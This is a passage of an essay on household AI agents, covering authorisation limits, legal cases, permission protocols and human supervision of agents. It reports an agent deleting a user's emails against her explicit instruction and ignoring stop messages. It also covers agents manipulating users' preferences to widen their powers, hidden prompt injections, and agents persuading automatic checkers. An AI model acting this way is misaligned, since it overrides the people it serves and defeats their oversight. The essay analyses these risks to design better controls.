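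The row on evidence also comes from Armesto and Kolb. In their example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The agent must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It may reserve a seat by itself if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must refer anything else to a person. An agent that finds a cheaper flight by reading last year's travel policy has still broken its authorisation.

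The authorisation should cover withdrawal in more detail than the table does. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes between revoking an agent's authority and shutting the agent down. The user can revoke the authority, but the company that runs the agent usually controls whether it is shut down. The agent may therefore still be running after she withdraws the grocery authorisation, with her card details in its memory and an order half finished. The authorisation should require the company to cancel unfinished orders, delete stored credentials and confirm that it has done so.

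A user also needs a way to check that a setting works. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, two Californians sued the AI company Perplexity on 27 November 2026. They allege that after they switched off access to their browsing history, Perplexity's browser, Comet, kept sending the company the full addresses of pages they visited. No court has ruled on the claim, and Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November.

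### When the user agrees and the site does not

What an agent is able to do, what the user has authorised and what the site allows can all differ. Suppose a user gives an agent the password to her energy supplier account so that it can read her meter data. The agent could use the same password to cancel her contract, which she has not authorised. The supplier's terms may also forbid software to log in at all, even with her permission.

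Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about the difference between the user's permission and the site's. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on public pages. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's agents in its store. Identifying the assistant would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so.

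Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the federal law applies to a person who enters a computer system, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user entered Amazon's system, with the assistant's help. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

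The ruling does not establish that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. The court found that Perplexity had probably not entered Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whose permission Perplexity would have needed. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

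Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court turned down its latest request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then shifted to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Meta's Muse (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

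At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest news, from 1 December, is that the judge cut part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet settled whether a site can enforce a ban on agents that its customers want to use.

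The August ruling also creates a risk for the household. If the user is the one who accesses the shop's site, she is probably also the one who breaks its terms, and she could lose her account. Her authorisation should list the sites on which the agent may act, require the agent to identify itself there, and tell it to stop if a site refuses. However, an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and a platform such as Amazon has a reason to block it because it has its own agent to promote. The household cannot solve that problem by drafting a better authorisation.

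### Tokens, mandates and chains of delegation

Written limits are of little use if the agent can ignore them, so engineers try to build them into the systems the agent uses. Many online services already use a standard called OAuth, which lets one program act for a user in another. For example, a user logs in to her supermarket's site and approves the agent's request, without giving the agent her password. The supermarket then gives the agent an access token, which is a digital pass with an expiry date and a list of permitted actions (its scope).

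Ibrahim and Li argue that such tokens suit agents poorly. A token's contents are fixed once the service issues it, but an agent may come up with actions that nobody thought to list. Tokens also become unwieldy when one agent passes work to another, because each handover needs another token nested in the last. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth with a token that records the delegation, so that a shop can tell that an agent is acting and for whom. This would address Amazon's complaint about agents that hide, though the shop could still turn the agent away.

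Payments need evidence that will hold up in a dispute. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses mandates, statements that the user signs cryptographically so that any later change is detectable. If she is present at the purchase, she signs the exact basket and price. If she will be away, she signs conditions in advance, such as a type of product, a price limit and an expiry date. A shop or bank can then compare the purchase with what she signed. Her signature is good evidence that she agreed, but it does not show what the agent told her beforehand.

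Ibrahim and Li propose storing permissions as a network of relations between people, agents and resources, and checking the network each time an agent tries to act. In their example, Bob is allowed to view a company folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent may open the folder only if an unbroken chain of delegation leads back to someone who is allowed to view it and the agent has an active session in the part of the company the folder belongs to. When the hour is up or someone ends the session, the next check fails.

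Ibrahim and Li also define a limit, K, on how many times agents may pass work on. With K = 0, the household's agent has to do everything itself. With K = 1, it may hand the tariff comparison to another agent, which is not allowed to pass it on again. They explain how to build this limit but leave it out of the core of their design.

Such checks work even when the language model has been fooled. A web page may contain hidden instructions to order gift cards, and the model may follow them, but the order will fail if the agent has no permission to buy gift cards. The weakness for a household is that the design needs every agent's actions to pass through a central system. A company can set that up for its own staff far more easily than two adults can for a supermarket, a bank and several energy suppliers.

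### How sure the agent has to be

A computer can enforce a weekly limit without any judgement, but other limits need interpretation. If the list includes "the usual washing powder" and the shop has replaced it with a new version, the agent has to estimate whether the authorisation covers the new one. Armesto and Kolb use the term delegation envelope for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action *a* falls inside the envelope if

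Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(R(*a*))

The left side is the probability that four conditions all hold: the action is what the user asked for (σ), it rests on permitted evidence (ε), it follows the permitted procedure (π), and the agent has the authority to take it (ι). R(*a*) measures how serious the action is. The threshold α stays the same or rises as seriousness increases.

Suppose the two adults later let the agent sign any electricity contract that meets conditions they have written down. The agent is 97% confident that it is authorised to place a €40 grocery order, and equally confident that it is authorised to sign a twelve-month electricity contract. If it needs 95% confidence for small grocery orders and 99% for yearly contracts, it places the order and refers the contract back to them.

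Armesto and Kolb do not work out what the thresholds should be. One simple approach is to compare the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake. Suppose that each question costs the user €1 in time and attention, an unauthorised grocery order costs her €20, and an unauthorised energy contract costs her €100. At 97% confidence, going ahead with the groceries has an expected cost of 0.03 × €20 = €0.60, less than the cost of asking. Going ahead with the contract has an expected cost of 0.03 × €100 = €3, so the agent should ask. In general, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake), which gives 95% for the groceries and 99% for the contract.

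A 99% threshold is stricter than it looks because it applies to all four conditions together. If the agent is 99% sure of each condition and they are independent, it is only about 96% sure that all four hold. It would need to be about 99.75% sure of each to sign the contract.

The method also depends on whether the agent's confidence is accurate. Of the actions an agent considers 97% likely to be authorised, about 97 in 100 should be. A household that signs one energy contract a year cannot check this, but a provider can. If it reviews 300 randomly chosen contracts that its agents signed and finds none unauthorised, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unauthorised contracts is below 1%. Armesto and Kolb's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so how well language models would do on such a check is an open question.

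An agent that shapes preferences can also raise its own confidence. After months of praising fixed prices, it may correctly predict that the user would approve a fixed tariff. The formula is safe against this only if σ and ι refer to what she authorised, not what she would now agree to. A provider could easily confuse the two, because predicted approval is much easier to measure.

### Consent that courts infer from conduct

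Courts have long had to decide what a principal authorised when the instructions did not cover the situation. Their rules apply to software only by analogy, but they show where a written authorisation needs extra protection. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American agency law, sets out the main rules.

Express authority comes from what the principal states, such as "reorder the goods on this list". Implied authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on her words and conduct. It includes the steps needed to do the job, such as choosing a delivery time, and it can grow if she repeatedly accepts something she never asked for.

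Apparent authority protects third parties who deal with an agent. If a user leads an energy supplier to reasonably believe that her agent may sign contracts, a contract the agent signs binds her even if she had privately told it not to sign. An agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have authority. Apparent authority can continue after the user withdraws her authorisation, until the supplier has reason to know of the withdrawal, so she should also notify the businesses her agent has dealt with.

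If an agent acts without authority and the principal later approves, she has ratified the act, and it counts as though she had authorised it from the start. She can approve in words or through conduct, such as knowingly keeping goods the agent bought.

Implied authority and ratification both treat the principal's later conduct as evidence of what she wants. This is sensible when the agent hasn't shaped that conduct. Suppose a human shopper adds an €8 scented candle to the weekly order and the principal keeps it. After a few weeks without complaint, the shopper can reasonably conclude that the principal likes candles. If an AI agent adds the candle and also sends her weekly messages about how much cosier homes with candles are, her silence is weaker evidence. But each candle she keeps still seems to widen the agent's authority, which gives it more opportunities to influence what she accepts.

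Ratification has a similar problem, with more money at stake. Suppose the agent signs a fixed tariff without authority, explains its advantages to the user for a month, and then asks whether she is happy with it. If she says yes, the provider can argue that she authorised the contract.

The Restatement contains some protection against this. Ratification does not bind a principal who was unaware of material facts, such as a cheaper offer that the agent had rejected. Someone who obtained ratification through misrepresentation, or other conduct that would make a contract voidable, cannot rely on it. Nor can an agent rely on it against a principal who ratified only to avoid a loss, such as an exit fee for leaving the tariff.

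These exceptions probably do not cover an agent that tells the truth selectively and with enthusiasm. Courts could close the gap by treating the agent's influence on the user's preference as a material fact that the provider must disclose before relying on her approval. This is an inference from the purpose of the rule, and no court is known to have adopted it. One objection is that businesses could no longer trust any approval. Applying the rule only between the user and the provider would largely answer this objection. A supplier that dealt with the agent in good faith could still hold the household to the contract, and the provider would have to compensate the household.

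The household can state in its authorisation, without waiting for the courts, that silence and continued use never widen the agent's powers, and that approving a purchase afterwards covers only that purchase. If the provider accepts these terms, they would govern the household's dealings with it.

### What people say they would delegate

People's wishes are a reasonable starting point for default limits. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, November 2026). The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. For one randomly chosen task from each area, each participant rated how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

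| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Household management averaged 2.09, close to personal finance. On finance, about as many people wanted to delegate everything as wanted to delegate nothing. A provider that sets a single default for its agent's powers to suit the average user will therefore give many people more delegation than they want and many others less.

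Participants trusted an AI agent working alone less (3.02 on a five-point scale) than a human worker (3.41) or a human-AI team (3.43). Those who trusted the agent more wanted to delegate more, and so did those who expected to save money. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, concern about privacy did not predict how much people would delegate.

Many participants who were open to some AI involvement wanted the agent to do most of the work and leave the final commitment to them. One would let an agent find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted the agent to show proof after cancelling subscriptions.

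Wheeler and colleagues interpret such answers as a preference for bounded autonomy. Their count only partly supports this, because just 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the user. But the question was about how the AI should do the task, and people may have assumed that they would make the final decision. Asking them directly who should make it would have been a better test.

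The survey has other limits as a guide to defaults. The tasks were hypothetical, and 61.9% of participants had a positive view of AI. People who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it, by about 0.16 points on the 0 to 4 scale. They may have learned from experience that AI does the task well, or the experience may have changed what they want to do themselves. People who like delegating may also have started earlier. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations, so a provider should not treat growing willingness to delegate as proof that its agent deserves more power.

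### Extra terms for an agent that shapes preferences

Agency law and the delegation protocols specify who may act, on what and for how long, but they mostly take the user's wishes as given. If the agent can influence those wishes, the authorisation needs further terms. The three proposed here are inferences from the evidence on preference shaping, and nobody has yet shown that they work in practice.

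The first is to record how the agent obtained each preference that it relies on. The household's record might look like this.

| Preference | How the agent obtained it | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries under €120 a week | The user wrote it down before she had the agent | Orders without asking |
| A guaranteed price is worth €60 a year | She said so after the agent had explained fixed tariffs | A recommendation, but no contract |
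| Prefers one brand of coffee | Inferred from four orders, three of which the agent had filled in | A suggestion that she can reject |

The entry should include the date, the user's own words, and what the agent had asked or shown her just before. A preference that arose in conversation with the agent may be genuine, so the agent need not ignore it, but it should carry less weight as a reason for the agent to act alone. The more serious the action, the more the agent should need a preference from another source.

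Such a record is sensitive because it documents what persuaded the user. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs that make an agent accountable can also be used for surveillance. They suggest layered records, limited access and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. The household could keep the full record on its own device and let a reviewer see only the entries relevant to a disputed purchase.

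Ibrahim and Li already give permissions an expiry date, and the preferences behind them should expire too. The user may have wanted price certainty after one alarming winter bill, and an agent that stores this as a permanent fact will still act on it three years later. When a preference expires, the agent should fall back on narrower powers until she has answered again. She should answer without seeing her previous reply or the agent's summary of it, since either could anchor her new answer.

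Too many expiry dates would wear her out, so it makes more sense to tie expiry to events than to the calendar. The preference for price certainty could expire two months before the contract ends, or when someone moves in or out. A preference for a brand of coffee hardly needs to expire, because she can change it at the next order with little loss.

Finally, the agent should not be able to widen its own powers by asking the user for consent. It may ask her to approve a particular purchase, but it may not suggest a higher spending limit, a longer authorisation or that it ask her fewer questions. An agent that starts with a limit of €100 and persuades the user to raise it by 10% every month will have a limit of about €314 after a year, even though no single increase looked large.

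This extends the principle in agency law that a human agent cannot enlarge their apparent authority by telling an outsider, such as a supplier, that they have more. An AI agent should likewise be unable to enlarge its actual authority by telling its user that it deserves more. The user can still widen the authorisation herself, on a settings page that shows her original limits and applies the change a day later. Narrowing it should take effect at once. Both adults should have to agree to a change that affects the electricity contract.

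The ban has to cover the provider too, or the request will come by email instead of through the agent. The ban will also be inconvenient for some users, because a person who never opens the settings may keep approving the same cat food order for years. The provider could help with a neutral yearly notice that lists the agent's current powers and offers to narrow, keep or widen them, with the order of these options varied between users.

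An agent could still influence the user until she opens the settings herself. The record of how her preferences arose would then be the main evidence of that influence, which is a reason to store it where the agent cannot edit it.

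## Overseeing an agent while it works

A written authorisation can limit the household's agent to €120 of groceries a week, but the agent can still order the wrong things within that limit, so someone has to check for mistakes. The user can approve actions in advance, watch the agent at work or check the results later. She can also have another person or program do some of the checking.

| Way of supervising | Cost | What it catches | How its failure shows |
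|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every step | An interruption for every action | Any error the user can see on the screen, before it does harm | She approves almost everything, ever faster |
| Approving only consequential steps | A few interruptions, and the work of deciding what counts as consequential | Expensive or irreversible errors | Harm comes from a step nobody had put on the list |
| Watching and interrupting | Constant attention | Errors slow enough to stop halfway | She notices too late, or the agent ignores her |
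| Reviewing afterwards | Some time each week, and any harm done before the review | Patterns, such as prices that creep upwards | The same error comes back, or the deadline for returns has passed |
| A separate checker | Money, access to private data and some wrongly blocked actions | Breaches of a stated rule, at any hour | Errors surface later that both the agent and the checker let through |

Whether a user should approve an action beforehand or review it afterwards depends mostly on what the action costs to undo. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe firms in which a subordinate acts without permission and a superior can reverse the decision later at a cost. The superior then accepts any mistake that costs less than the reversal. If returning a kettle costs the household's user €8 in postage and time, she will keep one that was €5 too expensive,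 which does little harm. If leaving an electricity contract costs €100, a review after signing won't lead her to correct any mistake that costs less than that, so she should approve contracts beforehand.

People also mix these methods. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who leaves all his own coding to an agent with an automatic checker. When the agent's work affects other teams, he goes back to approving each step himself.

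### The agent that emptied an inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails instead of waiting for approval from its user, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to the software developer Willison (2026), she had told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked from her phone what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She finally ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's own account that it had trashed and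 archived hundreds of emails.

Yue told other users that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The software then compressed the earlier text, and Yue believes her instruction was lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the instruction was only in the chat, whereas a rule in the agent's memory file would have survived.

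Her explanation is plausible but not certain. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had broken the rule. This is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the rule and models' accounts of their own past behaviour are often unreliable. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

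Under either explanation, the checkpoint was only an instruction that the model had to retain and follow. If the agent had been able to read emails but not delete them, the inbox would have been safe even if the model had lost the instruction.

The stop command's failure was a separate problem. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw recognised a plain "stop", but each of her messages contained other words. Version 2026.2.24, released shortly afterwards, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase must still be the whole message, so a panicking user may write something OpenClaw doesn't recognise. The household's agent should have a stop button outside the chat, and the user should test it during a harmless task before relying on it.

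Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford discussed the case at a trade fair in Barcelona and criticised technology companies for blaming their algorithms when something goes wrong. Yue did make a mistake, but the software's designers had allowed a chat message to be the only thing protecting a whole inbox from an agent.

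### Who decides when the user signs

If Yue's checkpoint had worked, the agent would have shown her a list of emails to delete. She could hardly have reread hundreds of emails, so she would have relied on the agent's description of them.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal learns enough to judge the options herself with probability *E*, and a human agent does so with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her best option, worth *B*. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the option he likes best, which is worth a fraction α of *B* to her on average. Her expected gain, after subtracting the cost *g*(*E*) of informing herself, is

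*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

Suppose the best tariff would save the household €200, the user has a 20% chance of understanding the market, the agent has a 95% chance, and α is 0.6. The agent then determines the outcome in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of cases, even though the user signs every contract. Her expected saving is €40 from the cases she understands and about €91 from the rest. If she refused to sign whenever she was uninformed, her expected saving would be only €40. So approving without understanding can be sensible, and telling users to be more careful will not change that.

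The agent's real authority grows when the principal has too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have little choice but to accept it. An agent that presents a tariff an hour before the offer expires puts the user in the same position.

Close supervision makes human subordinates put less effort into finding good options, because they expect to be overruled. Software does not lose motivation this way, so the household has less reason to limit its supervision. But the model also assumes that the agent cannot change which option the principal likes best. An agent that shapes preferences can raise the principal's measurement of α by bringing her wishes closer to its proposals.

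Taejin Park's *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise businesses. It argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep final approval. The household's agent goes further when it also writes the summary that the user relies on to approve its choice. "Fixed price for 24 months, protects you from increases, €5 a month more" may be accurate and still leave out a €100 exit fee, so the user can formally approve the contract without knowing about the fee.

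The approval screen should therefore take its facts from the supplier. For example, it can show the price, contract length and exit fee from the supplier's price sheet, with the agent's comments below or on another page. The screen must also accurately describe the action the user is approving. OpenClaw's February release closed a security gap that could let a command with hidden parts run under misleading approval text.

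Anthropic applied the same idea to an automatic checker for Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent might persuade the checker to approve something, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. In tests, the checker performed worse when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results.

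An uninformed user can still protect herself by withholding approval. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve a proposal until the agent shows her evidence that it isn't the harmful one. The household's user could refuse to sign any contract until she has seen the supplier's page on exit fees. This protects her from the worst tariffs but doesn't ensure that she gets the best one.

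### How people supervise agents in use

The best data on supervision come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions became more common too, rising from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the agent's start until it stops.)

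Experienced users interrupt agents more often, and Anthropic concludes that they switch from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. That may be true, but the increase doesn't show that users became more vigilant, because people who approve each step can refuse at the prompt and have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%).

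The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. These pauses are useful, but when the agent offers a choice, it also decides which options the user sees.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. If the same rate applied to the household, a day of 100 actions would include about one that the user could not undo, which favours asking the user to approve only selected actions. But Claude itself classified the actions. Nearly half of them also concerned software, so the rate for shopping may be quite different.

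### What a high acceptance rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier article by the company. A provider might present the high approval rate as proof that its agent nearly always does the right thing, and a critic as proof that nobody reads the requests.

The figure alone supports neither claim. If *w* is the share of requests that are wrong, *c* the share of those that users catch, and *f* the share of good requests that they reject by mistake, the rejection rate is

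*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*

Suppose users never reject a good request. They will reject 3% of requests if 3% are wrong and they catch all of them, but also if 20% are wrong and they catch only 15% of those.

Separating these cases requires planting errors and counting how many people catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

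The testers caught only six commands that the checker missed. Requiring both to approve every action would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the checker alone. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the checker still misses 11% of dangerous commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the checker it was testing. It made the checker the default for most individual users of Claude Code in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

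Users approve plans less readily than single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task. Plans may be more debatable, but they also come before the work starts and give the user something she can judge. The household's agent could likewise show one plan for the week's shopping instead of asking about each item.

A very high acceptance rate can even be a sign of effective control. The forum post *rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where the agent really decides, from a powerful one, where the possibility of refusal keeps the agent from proposing anything the principal would dislike. Aghion and Tirole likewise warn that counting how often a superior overrules subordinates is misleading, because subordinates don't propose what they expect to be rejected. If an agent shapes preferences, users may also approve its proposals because it has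 taught them to.

A 97% approval rate does show that people rarely object when asked, so most requests interrupt them without changing anything. To find out whether the user would object to a bad proposal, the second adult in the household could add an absurd item to the agent's list once a month and see whether the user removes it before the order goes out.

### A day with 100 actions

Suppose the agent takes 100 actions in a day, including searches, messages and orders, and two are wrong. It orders the wrong washing powder, which costs the household €3, and an unsuitable appliance, which costs €100. The user has about eight minutes for approvals, so she can spend 5 seconds on each action or 50 seconds on each of the 10 most consequential, which include the appliance order but not the washing powder.

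The estimate for approving everything uses the catch rates from Anthropic's test, which were 17% for the first 50 actions and 5% for the rest. If errors are equally likely at any point, she has an 11% chance of catching each one. The estimate for the ten longer checks uses an invented catch rate of 60%.

| | Approves all 100 | Approves the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the appliance | 11% | 60% |
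| Chance of catching the washing powder | 11% | 0% |
| Wrong actions caught, on average | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Loss prevented, on average | €11.33 | €60 |

The advantage depends on the assumptions. If she gives ten requests no more attention than the first ones got in Anthropic's test, the catch rate is 17%, and she catches fewer errors than by approving everything (0.17 against 0.22). She still prevents a larger loss (€17 against €11.33) because she checks the expensive purchase while she is fresh.

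If the agent decides what counts as consequential, it can leave the appliance off the list, and the user will miss it. She should set the rule herself, for example by requiring her approval for anything over €50, anything with a contract and any message to a new recipient.

An automatic checker could look at all 100 actions. In Anthropic's tests, an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, the checker would stop an average of 1.66 of the two wrong actions and wrongly block an action every two or three days.

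That is probably too optimistic for the household. A checker can compare the washing powder with a written list, but it may have no record that the appliance won't fit under the kitchen shelf. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but treated a vague request as permission, much as a household checker might accept "sort out the electricity" as permission to sign a contract.

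These catch rates don't apply to a purchase that the user approves because the agent has changed what she wants. If the agent spent months persuading her that she needed the appliance, she can read the order carefully for 50 seconds and confirm only that the agent is ordering the right model.

### Whether people rely on agents sensibly

Asking people to think before they accept advice helps in some settings. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a task with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to either make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice straight away with an explanation.

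However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A provider that chooses features by user satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the most effective ones. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others. The task had correct answers, whereas the user's taste for price certainty can't be right or wrong.

People seem to become more cautious as an agent's role grows. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain about their values and built three AI advisers for each person. One recommended the decision that the person's values seemed to favour and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third shared the person's values but recommended the opposite decision.

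Participants read advice on eight everyday dilemmas and then chose an adviser. In 40% of choices, they picked the one that shared their values but not their decision, compared with 31% for the one that shared both and 29% for the one that shared only the decision. This preference faded when they considered the advisers for new tasks. They refused to use any adviser in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them.

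The 40% may mean that people value being challenged by someone who cares about the same things. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have picked the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with it. The study measured which adviser people chose, so it cannot show whether they would notice an adviser's mistakes.

In the study's materials, the researchers could justify either decision with the same value, and a household's agent could do the same. An agent that knows the user values security can recommend a fixed tariff because it protects her from price rises, or a variable one because it doesn't tie her to a contract. Reasons that fit her values are therefore poor evidence that the agent chose the right tariff for her.

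### Guarding a decision against the agent's influence

For a decision like the yearly tariff, the user can limit the agent's influence by deciding as much as possible before she sees its recommendation. She could write down the most she would pay for a guaranteed price, the longest contract she would accept and which of the two matters more. If she later chooses something outside those limits, she should write down why. She should also keep the first version, even if she prefers the second, because people often change their answers when an AI system disagrees with them, as in the experiment with faces.

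She also needs options that the agent did not choose. The screen could always include her current tariff, the cheapest eligible one from an independent comparison site and one drawn at random from the rest, all in the same format. The random tariff will usually be worse than the agent's suggestions. But if, across many households, users who see only the suppliers' facts often prefer it to the agent's top suggestion, the provider has reason to examine how the agent makes its shortlist.

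A second source helps most if it doesn't share the agent's defaults. Another agent may run on a similar model, and different instructions may not be enough to change those defaults. Taejin Park compared versions of an open model before and after the training that instils its developer's values, and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances of a business decision called for it. A consumer organisation or a friend who has used both kinds of tariff would be more independent.

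If the user asks a second agent, she could tell it to argue against the first one's choice. Park cites economic research by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, which found that advocates present selective information but that competition between them limits the damage. An opposing agent would have a reason to mention the exit fee. This approach helps with omitted facts, but it helps less if both agents assume that a sensible household wants predictable bills.

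These precautions might take an hour, which is reasonable for a year-long contract but excessive for a box of washing powder. For groceries, the user could compare one order a month with what is on the shop's shelves.

The second adult is the easiest independent source for the household to consult, as long as he looks at the suppliers' offers before he hears which one she prefers. Otherwise the agent can influence him through her.

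## Giving users and affected people a way to contest what the agent did

The second adult may disagree with the tariff, or first hear of it when the bill arrives. He then needs someone who will examine his objection and has the power to correct any mistake. The user needs the same if she later decides that the agent misled her. One influential account of freedom makes the ability to check power a condition of being free. On that account, a complaints procedure is important even if the agent is usually right.

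### Power that depends on goodwill

Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) argues that one party dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Misrepresentation includes manipulating how someone understands an option.

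A person can be dominated without being interfered with. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire an employee for her political views but lets her speak as she wishes at election time. She speaks freely only because he permits it. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos, 2021) illustrates the idea with Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Torvald has great legal power over his wife, Nora, but denies her almost nothing except macaroons. She is still unfree, because she would lose her freedom of action if he turned against her.

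The provider of the household's agent has similar power over the user's choice of tariff. It could drop a cheap offer from the list or have the agent describe it misleadingly. Even if its current managers are too decent to do either, their successors could do both. A generous refund policy is like Torvald's kindness if the provider can cancel it whenever it likes.

On this view, people need some control over those who can interfere with them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) calls this control "antipower", Pettit's term, and finds that users of social media and advertising algorithms have little of it. One way to give users more is to let them contest a decision before someone the provider doesn't control, and require the provider to accept the result. Laws against particular kinds of interference also help, and Pettit thinks social norms and the fear of losing others' esteem are sometimes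 enough.

Hamilton also discusses the objection that algorithms have no will and therefore cannot dominate anyone. That objection is a good reason to look at the provider instead of the software. Pettit adds that a party can dominate only if it knows about its power. A provider that didn't know its agent changes users' tastes would not, strictly speaking, dominate them in that way. This condition seems to reward ignorance, but it probably matters little in practice, because every provider knows that it writes the agent's instructions and could use them to steer people.

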